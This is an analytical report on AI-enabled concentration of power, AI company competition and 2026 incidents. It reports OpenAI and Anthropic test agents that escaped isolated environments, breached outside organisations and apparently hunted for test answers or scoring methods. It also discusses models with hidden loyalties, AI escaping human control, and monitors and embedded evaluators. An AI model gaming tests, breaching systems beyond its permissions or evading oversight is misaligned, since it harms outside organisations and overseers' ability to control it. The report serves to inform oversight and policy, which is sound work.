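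Less ambitious abuses of power, such as weakening political opponents, can work with much simpler AI than robot soldiers would need. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems in democratic and authoritarian countries and finds that the features that help authoritarian rule, such as centralised data, weak oversight and too much reliance on automated decisions, don't require accurate or advanced AI. Police can intimidate people with a mediocre system because they still arrest those it wrongly identifies as dissidents.

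### Losing influence without a plot

People could also lose control of their societies without anyone trying to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people. We can influence these systems deliberately, by voting or boycotting a company, but we also influence them just by working and buying things. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy.

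If AI becomes a better substitute for human work, this could change step by step:

1. Companies replace workers with AI. A company that keeps people in charge loses business to one that doesn't, so even reluctant managers follow.
2. Less income goes to workers, who then have less to spend. Businesses have less reason to produce what they want.
3. Governments raise more of their revenue from AI profits and less from wages. They also need fewer officials and soldiers, so they have less reason to listen to citizens.
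4. AI companies spend part of their growing wealth on influencing laws and public opinion, which makes the earlier steps harder to reverse.
5. Eventually people can't direct enough of society's resources to get what they want, and perhaps not even enough to meet their basic needs.

Every decision along the way could be legal and made in good faith. An auditor searching for secret loyalties might find none, because each AI system could be doing exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that making individual systems follow their designers' intentions isn't enough to stop the process. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

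The early stages might even feel like success, because people could grow richer through investments or government payments while their share of economic decisions shrank. The researchers call this relative disempowerment, as opposed to absolute disempowerment, in which people can't afford necessities. Relative disempowerment matters partly because it could weaken strikes. A general strike today would stop the economy, but if AI did 95% of the work and could do the rest if necessary, the strikers might lose their wages without causing much inconvenience.

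States that live on oil revenue offer a partial comparison. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that such governments lose the incentive to look after their people, and names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman. It also claims that most people in these countries live in abject poverty, which isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. The rulers of those two countries share much of the wealth but give citizens little say in government, which is closer to relative disempowerment. Norway grew rich on oil and stayed democratic, probably because its democratic institutions were already strong.

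There are other reasons to doubt that people would lose their influence. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments try hard to please them because they vote. The share of American income that goes to workers has also held steady through many earlier waves of automation. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do more complex ones, whereas AI could compete in nearly all mental work. That may be true, but the share has been stable so far.

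*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that the gradual accounts all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stalls for a decade at the level of a good assistant, the process may never get beyond its first step. Sienicki and Sienicki add that concentrated power doesn't by itself amount to permanent disempowerment, and that someone still has to explain why the available means of correction fail. In the fourth step, companies use their wealth to influence the laws and opinions that might restrain them. That is a reasonable explanation, but nobody has shown that voters couldn't respond.

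Gradual disempowerment could also make a coup easier. Forethought expects citizens to be less able to resist one if the government no longer depends on their taxes. A general strike might one day fail to stop a leader who doesn't need the population's work.

### Unreliable AI, rivals and betrayal

The coup scenarios all assume that AI works very well. Suppose a secret plot involves 100,000 separate tasks, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of exposing it. If these risks are independent, the plot has only about a 37% chance of staying secret. A plotter would therefore have even more reason than an ordinary customer to avoid a model as unreliable as GPT-6.1 Astra. Unreliability is a strong objection to the company route with present technology, but a weaker one to the government route, where the leader acts openly and can recover from a mistake.

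Another objection is that other people will have powerful AI too, so the opposition could use it to plan a defence against a president's coup. When Filan raised this, Davidson replied that the president could have an advantage from controlling the robots and the offices with legal authority, even without a cleverer model. The opposition might get excellent advice from their AI, but they couldn't install it in the army's robots. Rival systems therefore help most before deployment, when people can use them to look for secret loyalties or to warn legislators about a bad contract. They are also a better defence against a company than against a government, as long as no company is far ahead of the others. Forethought recommends dividing access to the best systems as one countermeasure.

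A plotter might also lose power to his own AI. Filan argued that a company able to build a model with a hidden loyalty should worry that the model is hiding another loyalty. He thought even a one in 20 chance of this should deter a chief executive who already lives comfortably. Davidson answered that the company could keep some tests secret from the model, and that an executive already selling the model widely must have accepted some risk. But he conceded that a plotter would have to spread his system through the army faster than he otherwise would, and that someone who took the danger seriously would hesitate.

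Fear of betrayal by the AI may deter a careful plotter, but a reckless one, or one who wrongly trusts his tests of the AI, would go ahead. That would be worse for everyone else, because he would overthrow the government and dismiss the people who might have kept watch on the AI, and the AI could then remove him and escape human control.

### Would one well-meaning ruler be acceptable?

*Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025) optimistically predicts that researchers will succeed in building AI systems that follow the words and intent of their instructions and report honestly on what they have done. But it does not assume that the outcome will be good. An obedient system could still serve a bad master, which raises the question of whether even a good master would be acceptable.

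The case for a single ruler is stronger than it first sounds. Dictators have often been cruel because they feared rivals, and a ruler with overwhelming AI would have none to fear. He could end arms races and make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing. He would have better advice than any previous ruler, and a secure person in good circumstances may become kinder over time.

Someone who used AI to take over a country could ask it to help him understand other people's lives, but he would have no pressing reason to become kinder. In the Swiss experiments, even honest people who became leaders by chance took more for themselves once they gained power. Someone who takes over a country by force has also shown that he is willing to override millions of people.

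The deeper problem is that nobody could correct a mistake. Suppose we were 90% confident that a particular person would rule well. Voters often choose with less confidence than that, but they can choose again a few years later. Forethought warns that a ruler with loyal AI could replace even his closest allies and use the AI to pursue his goals far into the future. A one-in-ten chance of misrule is much more serious if the misrule might never end. Even if he ruled well, people would depend on him staying kind and have no way to refuse or replace him.

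Davidson would rather have AI systems that obey the law than systems that obey one person. Filan pointed out that this could also go wrong, because the law is often unclear and an automated army that always enforced existing law might have crushed the illegal rebellion that founded the United States. Davidson agreed that naive rules could lock in too much, and suggested that in a constitutional crisis AI might have to weigh what is best for society in the long run. But the people who trained an automated army would largely have determined how it acted in such a crisis, even if it only stood aside, and they might have done so years earlier without realising it.

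## Could one AI company gain a lasting lead?

Rival AI systems protect people from a power-hungry company only while no company is far ahead of the others. None is now, and the few firms that supply nearly all the strongest models keep overtaking each other. This could change quickly if AI did most AI research, because a company a few months ahead might then have a much larger advantage than it would today.

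### From chips to customers

The AI industry is more concentrated in some layers than in others. In a qualitative review, *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, Marciniak (2026) recommends looking at the whole chain from chips to customers, because competing models may depend on the same cloud company or chip supplier. Nvidia designs most of the advanced processors that AI companies use, and TSMC in Taiwan makes chips for both Nvidia and its competitors. Amazon, Microsoft and Google own much of the data-centre capacity that other AI developers rent.

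Very few companies can pay for that capacity. Anthropic has committed to spending nearly $900 billion on computing, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). That is about eleven years of revenue at its October rate. The company spent nearly $9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, almost four times as much as a year earlier.

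Suppliers also own part of their customers. In November 2025 Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which agreed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's computing capacity, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025). A year later Microsoft and Nvidia bought more shares in a $26 billion private sale, as did Google, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Google is Anthropic's supplier, shareholder and competitor.

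The private sale accompanied Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November 2026, which raised a record $81.3 billion and was the first by a developer of frontier models. We now have audited accounts and a prospectus for Anthropic, but still rely on leaks for OpenAI. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) cites a Reuters report, based on an unnamed source, that OpenAI told investors its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by the end of the year. The commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, already puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $70 billion.

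| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue | $81 billion on 31 October, from its prospectus | $50–70 billion, from unnamed sources and a commentator |
| Market value | About $1.3 trillion after the first day of trading, or $1.8 trillion counting stock options and similar rights | $1.25 trillion, its reported target in a private funding round |
| Computing commitments | Nearly $900 billion | About $750 billion, from a commentator |

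Annualised revenue, or run rate, is the revenue a company would make in a year at its latest rate. Anthropic's actual revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Its revenue in the third quarter alone was $17 billion, but it made an operating loss of $567 million.

The two companies' valuations are close, so investors don't seem confident that either company in particular will dominate. They could still believe that one of them will.

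OpenAI has already lost a large lead among business customers. Its share of business use fell from 50% in 2023 to 25% in 2025, behind Anthropic's 32% and ahead of Google's 20%, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025). The article does not name the source of these figures, so they are only a rough guide.

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding the results, which gives a monopoly 10,000. OpenAI's share alone put the total at 2,500 or more in 2023. In 2025 the three leaders' shares gave 2,049, and the other firms could have raised the total to at most 2,458 if none was bigger than Google. Concentration therefore fell but stayed above 1,800, the threshold for a highly concentrated market in American merger guidelines.

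Spending is also spread across several models. GPT-6 Astra received about 13% of the business AI spending tracked by the payments company Ramp, and Claude Fable about 8%, according to data Reuters cited in September. Anthropic had 11,900 customers spending at least $100,000 a year by the end of September, up from just over 1,500 nine months earlier, so large customers can evidently move quickly. Meta, one of Anthropic's biggest customers, is trying to use Claude less as it builds its own models.

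### How often the lead changes

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and it kept the highest score for about twelve months. None of the later leaders has stayed on top for even four. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times after February 2024, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

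This count makes the competition look fiercer than it was, because it includes companies replacing their own models. On the scores that Epoch AI published in mid-2026, OpenAI held the record from August 2025 until June 2026, except for just over three weeks when Google's Gemini 3 Pro was ahead. In Epoch AI's other edition of the scores, Google also led for two weeks in February and March. But OpenAI's lead was very small. In June, GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.3 points ahead of Claude Fable 5, far less than the margin of error.

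In a newer count, Globaia, which charts Epoch's data, found that the lead has passed between laboratories 12 times since GPT-4's release, or roughly once every three months since GPT-4 lost it.

In November 2026 the leader depended on the test:

- On the Artificial Analysis index, another combined score, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Claude Opus 5.5 by 60 points to 59 early in the month, according to Souissi (2026), in *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus*. Within days Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken both with 65 (PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*).
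- GPT-6.2 Astra led a new test of 206 professional tasks in fields such as chip design and law, although Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, judged it bad at software engineering.
- Google had the top three places on Arena, where users compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. Meta was fourth and Anthropic fifth, and OpenAI had no model in the top ten, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026).

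Open-weight models are further behind, but not by much. Since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on Epoch AI's index. Mozilla estimated the lag in September at just over four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. The true lag may be longer. The frontier has advanced by about 15 points a year since April 2024, according to Epoch AI, and at that pace gaining 8 points would take more than six months. Companies also hold back some of their strongest models, which therefore have no score, according to Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months*.

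Every model that has led Epoch AI's index since 2023 is American, and Epoch finds that Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. Users may hardly notice the gap. In November, the best Chinese model on Arena ranked 22nd, 39 points behind the leader, so people comparing the two would prefer the leader's answer only about 56% of the time. But a gap that is small in everyday answers could matter much more in long tasks such as hacking or AI research.

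### How a small lead could become a large one

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks that today's close race could end abruptly. Her argument, made by Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, runs as follows:

1. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years.
2. At some point AI will match people at AI research, and may then speed that research up enormously.
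3. The company that gets there first will make far more progress in each month of its lead than it does now.
4. It could soon have AI so much stronger than everyone else's that neither human institutions nor rival AI could defend against it.

Governments would then rely entirely on the leading company's AI to protect them from that same AI. The company could also keep its best system to itself and use it to develop weapons. Cotra says all this depends on AI progress becoming very fast.

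The effect of speed is easy to calculate. Suppose that capability doubles every *d* months, that the leader is *L* months ahead, and that progress becomes *s* times as fast. The leader's capability, divided by the follower's, is then

2<sup>*s* × *L* / *d*</sup>

Globaia gives a doubling time of about four months for the length of task that AI can complete on its own. With that figure, the leader's advantage would be:

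| Pace of progress | One-month lead | Four-month lead | Seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's pace | 1.2 times | 2 times | 3.4 times |
| Three times as fast | 1.7 times | 8 times | 38 times |
| Ten times as fast | 5.7 times | 1,024 times | about 185,000 times |

At today's pace, if the follower's AI could finish a job that takes a person one week, the leader's could finish one that takes two weeks. If progress were three times as fast, the leader's AI could finish one that takes eight weeks. The leading company would still have to build factories, win customers and persuade officials, so it wouldn't be eight times as powerful. The bottom row is too extreme to take literally, but it shows why people who expect very fast progress worry about leads that seem trivial today.

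A large lead may not last. Suppose that the rate of progress triples for any company whose AI reaches a certain level, and that the leader reaches it four months before the follower. Over those four months, the leader's advantage grows from twofold to eightfold. Then the follower speeds up too, and the advantage stops growing. The follower is still only four months behind, so it will eventually have everything the leader has now.

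The lead would last only if progress kept accelerating, so that the gap kept widening, or if the leader used its four months to stop the follower from catching up. It could, for example, buy up the available chips, sabotage a rival's training runs, or win a government's protection. Cotra's argument therefore depends on how much a company could do in a few months as well as on how fast AI improves.

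### Does AI research already feed on itself?

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better successors, which build better ones in turn. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* when this would accelerate progress without more people or computing power.

Their estimate starts with a model that scores one point higher on Epoch's index. The better model makes research more productive by some percentage, which improves the algorithms (the methods for training and running AI) by about the same percentage. Each 1% improvement in the algorithms raises the next model's score by about 0.065 points. This feedback loop sustains itself if the original point leads to at least one more, which requires each point to raise research productivity by at least about 15%.

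Cunningham and colleagues estimate that engineers' productivity has actually risen by about 9% for each point that AI models have gained. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, AI had no clear benefit for engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, which is a compound gain of about 9% a point. They would have had to become roughly ten times as productive to reach the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think that even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

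This is reassuring, but the threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. The researchers assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, while one of the studies they list estimates a tenfold improvement. If that were right and the other figures stayed the same, the threshold would fall to about 7% and the loop would already sustain itself. If research effort has been growing faster than they assume, the threshold would be higher. They expect the 9% to rise, because recent models have helped researchers much more than early ones did.

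A feedback loop can also widen a lead without sustaining itself. At 9%, each point leads to about 0.6 of another, which leads to about 0.36 of another, and so on, for a total of about 2.5. In this simple model, even feedback that dies out can make progress more than twice as fast as it would be without feedback. Some of that gain is already part of today's pace. But a temporary burst of progress might be enough for a company that was already ahead, so Cotra's scenario could begin well before the 15% threshold.

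Other evidence suggests that AI increasingly helps to build AI. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Anthropic compared its models' decisions about AI research with those made by people, and Claude Mythos Preview did better than the people 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models from 2025. Both figures come from the companies themselves, as do most figures of this kind.

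The evidence against acceleration mostly concerns what AI can't replace. Researchers have to test new ideas in experiments, which used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024. If a company gained a million excellent AI researchers but no more chips, most might spend their time waiting for results. Some improvements also have a ceiling, since a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. And AI might get much better at narrow tasks with checkable answers, such as making code run faster, without getting better at choosing which problems to work on.

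In a survey published in August 2025, the typical expert gave a 20% chance that effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The typical superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of predictions, gave 8%. Both probabilities are low, but high enough to justify preparing for such a speedup.

### What could break a lead

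A company could suddenly lose its lead if someone stole the trained parameters of its best model. The thief would have the model without paying to develop it, but would still need data centres to run it on a large scale. A state could provide those much more easily than a criminal.

Imitation is slower but has been more reliable. People take their knowledge with them when they change jobs, and Anthropic began in 2021 with researchers who had left OpenAI. Competitors can also study a model that is on sale and train their own on its answers. A company can limit this by keeping its best model in-house, but then it can't sell access to that model. With nearly $900 billion of computing to pay for, Anthropic would find it hard to give up that revenue for long, unless it earned as much from the model in some other way or investors were willing to wait.

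Shared suppliers usually help the developers that are behind. Nvidia and the cloud companies would have less bargaining power if only one AI developer survived, so they have a reason to keep several in business. But they could deliver scarce chips to a favoured developer first, and Google, one of the cloud companies, has its own models to favour. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its suppliers rely on outside financing, and that the computing capacity it has been promised may arrive late, cost more or never arrive. A financial crisis could therefore hurt the leader, although weaker competitors might run out of money first, leaving the industry more concentrated.

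Shortages of power and chips likewise stop the leader from turning better algorithms into much better models, but they also make it harder for a follower to catch up with a company that has already secured its supply. Local opposition is one cause of these limits. It led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a report cited by Cunningham and colleagues. On the figures available, Anthropic's computing commitments are only about a fifth larger than OpenAI's, so neither has kept the other from securing computing power.

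Governments could break a lead more forcefully by halting a project, ordering a company to share its technology or taking the company over. One of Cotra's readers replied that governments would probably nationalise AI companies, partly or fully, before any company could overpower them, and that this was the likelier danger. The government would then hold the lead instead of the company. Governments can also protect a company's lead. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that AI companies lack "huge moats" and that he fears a "safety cartel", a form of regulatory capture.

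### A few firms or one?

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, lead most AI rankings, with Meta close behind on some. They depend on even fewer chip makers and cloud companies. This is already a considerable concentration of power. If all the leading companies refused the same kind of request or raised their prices together, many customers would have to accept it or use a weaker model.

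No single firm dominates. The lead on Epoch's index has passed from one company to another about every three months, OpenAI lost half its share of business use in two years, and anyone with enough computing power can download a model that is less than a year behind the leading ones. A customer who dislikes one company's terms can switch to another, which limits the power of each company but only weakly limits the power of all of them together.

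One company could still pull ahead. This record comes from a period when people did most of the research, and Cotra's argument is about what happens when AI does most of it. The rankings might not show this change, because a company whose AI was rapidly improving itself could keep its best system private and appear level with its competitors.

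## How well have AI companies governed the systems they hold back?

A company that keeps its best AI system private asks others to trust its supervision. In 2026 that supervision failed at both OpenAI and Anthropic when agents they were testing or training got into other organisations' computers. OpenAI learned of the largest attack from the victim. Both companies also delayed work or withheld models though no law required it, but outsiders could check only part of what they gave up.

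### Agents that got out

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face and a series of other incidents. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of agents attacked the platform for about two and a half days, and OpenAI claims it realised it had lost control of them only after Hugging Face contacted it. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives 20 July as the day the company concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion four days earlier.

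Anthropic's models also got out of isolated test environments and into the real systems of outside organisations, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the company disclosed three such breaches on 30 July, the earliest from April. Reuters reported a fourth in September.

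| Developer and date | Who was affected | Discovery and disclosure | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from April | Three outside organisations | Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July, three to four months after the first | METR opened an investigation |
| OpenAI, June | Australian government websites, where agents allegedly reached non-public data | Public only after the Hugging Face attack, so at least two weeks later | California cites the case in its lawsuit |
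| OpenAI, July | Hugging Face, including five customer datasets | Hugging Face went public on 16 July, and OpenAI recognised its agents on 20 July | OpenAI paused some training, isolated its tests more strictly and let in outside investigators; California sued |
| OpenAI, 20 September | An outside chatbot service | OpenAI allegedly noticed within minutes but took two more hours to stop the run; it disclosed the incident within days | OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models |

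OpenAI had made 27 such incidents public by November, but California says the company told investigators of more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. If both figures are right, the public had heard of at most a third. The state's list includes the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and RubyGems, where programmers share code. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* adds foreign government databases that held sensitive health information. Some agents also allegedly gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's critical systems.

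No court has tested these claims. The number 80 counts occasions on which OpenAI itself reported losing control of agents during testing, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. According to Smalley's (2026) *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, the state also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about and answered subpoenas largely with public information and blog posts. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had engaged constructively with the state and that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". Amodei had already written in September that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including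 at Anthropic.

The penalties could be trivial for OpenAI. California asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the total would be $400,000, about what OpenAI takes in every four minutes. A court might count violations differently, and an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter much more than the penalties.

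### What kind of failure was this?

Nobody appears to have used these agents to gain power. In July, the agents seem to have been trying to do well on a test. Hugging Face's investigators think the agents were looking for the answers, while METR thought they were mostly trying to find out how the test was scored. The incidents are therefore evidence about loss of control, and only indirect evidence for the claim that people misuse power.

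The experiments nevertheless affected outsiders who had not agreed to them and could not have known about them. Hugging Face had to investigate and repair its systems, and Australians had no say in whether a company in San Francisco let its agents near their government's data. The damage so far has been small. Hugging Face found no effect on customers' content beyond the five datasets, whose names suggested a link to the tests. Amodei agrees that the economic damage was minimal but worries that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He wants the industry to slow down, though a slowdown would also hurt the company he runs.

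About 700 agents took part in the July attack, and OpenAI did not notice for days. A company that misses this might also fail to notice an employee or chief executive deliberately telling a few agents to do something similar.

OpenAI's monitoring improved between July, when it heard from the victim after days, and September, when it apparently noticed the run within minutes. But nothing stopped the September run automatically. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, or roughly 150 an hour. At that pace, agents could take another 300 actions if people spent two hours deciding what to do.

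According to OpenAI, the main model in the July attack was an internal research model with reduced safeguards. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing models just before release would not have helped, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

We can't use these cases to rank the companies. The four disclosed breaches at Anthropic and the more than 80 incidents at OpenAI aren't comparable, because the two numbers count different things and a company that searches its records thoroughly will find more. We also don't know how many test runs went well. If there were a million, 80 failures would be very few, but even one more could do serious harm if it reached a hospital.

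### Pauses and delays

In response to the July attack, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) for two weeks. It said in *Path to Astra* that it also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI paused more widely after the September incident and says this put it at a competitive disadvantage, which outsiders can't measure. It still released a stronger model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, less than eight weeks later.

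The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is easier to check, at least for customers, who could see that the model did not go on sale in October. OpenAI went without its new flagship for between two and seven weeks, until GPT-6.2 replaced it.

Anthropic postponed the start of pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Amodei says this was a precaution rather than a response to an incident. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the delay freed staff to fix more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems. Fixing that many is impressive, but it also means Anthropic had been building frontier models on systems with at least that many security issues, whatever their severity.

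Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). That is a fair description, since the median lead on Epoch AI's index has lasted about seven weeks, and a six-week delay could take up most of that time. But Anthropic kept selling new models. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The same commentary notes that investors did not treat the delay as a disaster. The shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, though index funds were also due to buy the stock that day.

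Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, but the company had already told investors of a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, filed on 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk. This gave investors some assurance that a delay took place, though none that the company used the time well. Tech Trenches therefore goes slightly too far in concluding that no outsider can audit the delay.

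Anthropic has also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of others. These steps are less well known than the training delay, but the first is unusual because it limits the company's own use of a model, and private systems are used mostly inside the companies that build them.

The 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help to improve later ones does little to slow progress directly, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make them 10% faster, they lose about 1.4 days' work during the wait, and they would lose only six to nine over the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for everyone. The rule's main value is that staff get two weeks to find out what is wrong with a model before it is used to develop the next one. Alignment, security and safety research are exempt, and Anthropic decides what belongs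 in those categories.

### A pledge to pause, withdrawn

These delays were more fully voluntary than they would have been a year earlier. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the published safety policies of 12 AI companies in December 2025. Eight of the policies, including Anthropic's, set conditions for halting a model's development, but those of xAI, Amazon, Cohere and Naver did not.

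Two months later, Anthropic dropped its policy's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The leading companies are usually within a few months of each other, so this condition may rarely hold. Anthropic would be free to continue when competition is close, which is when it is most tempted to cut corners.

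One reasonable argument for the change is that if a careful company stops and a careless one doesn't, the careless one gets ahead and the world may be no safer. A company that knows it would break its promise in that situation is also more honest if it withdraws it. But people wanted the promise because it would bind Anthropic when stopping was expensive, and it doesn't really do that if Anthropic can rewrite it at that point.

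Anthropic then did more than its new policy required by delaying training in the autumn, during a close race and shortly before selling shares to the public. So its conduct has not simply weakened along with its written commitments. But outsiders must now predict what Anthropic's leaders will choose to do, whereas before they could at least point to a rule. Amodei still says that the company would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely. The commentator Mowshowitz, who publishes as thezvi, objects that Amodei doesn't explain how Anthropic would find this out.

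### Evaluators with an employee's access

In September Amodei promised to give embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to Anthropic, which could make such conduct easier to check. The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic made an awkward first choice of embedded evaluator when it named Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already ran a joint business group, and agreed to fund the work directly. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators had published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

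On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had also given six people from METR access to its internal AI tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They have company laptops, desks and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Others, such as SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

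OpenAI announced its programme a month later, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The largest described team comes from Apollo Research, which sets out its terms in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The two arrangements look similar until one compares the details:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
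| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | OpenAI approves a list of staff in advance, and Apollo can ask to speak to others |
| Publishing | Anthropic has no veto but can remove narrow categories, such as customer data | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
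| Explaining what is missing | Allowed | Allowed |

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. This right is valuable because readers will at least learn where the gaps are.

OpenAI's other three assessors have narrower jobs. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of the company's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and test its monitoring. Goodfire, which analyses what happens inside models, seems more like a contractor than an inspector. It will publish some findings but work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety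 agreement with four firms*.

Critics say this is not what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees at all, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the magazine's description of the terms matches the assessors' own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of the pledge.

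OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also has a legitimate reason for caution, because every outsider with access is another way for secrets to leak. METR had two notable security incidents in 2026, and in one of them attackers stole a key to public models. This risk may justify keeping the most sensitive code from outside evaluators, but it is a weaker reason for choosing which employees they can talk to.

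Even generous access may not be enough for so few people. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier company and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Anthropic's busiest platform has 30,000 agents, or 5,000 for each of the six METR researchers. The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack had the same problem. According to Mother Jones, three researchers had a total of six days on site and had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, whose results were often wrong, overconfident or hard to follow.

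In November, METR reported under the scheme that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. But Anthropic had already published similar claims about itself, so we have yet to see what happens when an embedded evaluator finds something the company badly wants to keep quiet.

Amodei hopes that companies will copy each other's good practices, in what he calls a "race to the top". He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. Embedded evaluation is a fair test of this idea. OpenAI quickly copied Anthropic's promise, and probably would not have done so if Anthropic had kept quiet. OpenAI then put a more limited version into practice, perhaps because recruits and customers notice whether a company has outside evaluators more readily than what those evaluators can see.

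### Warnings from staff

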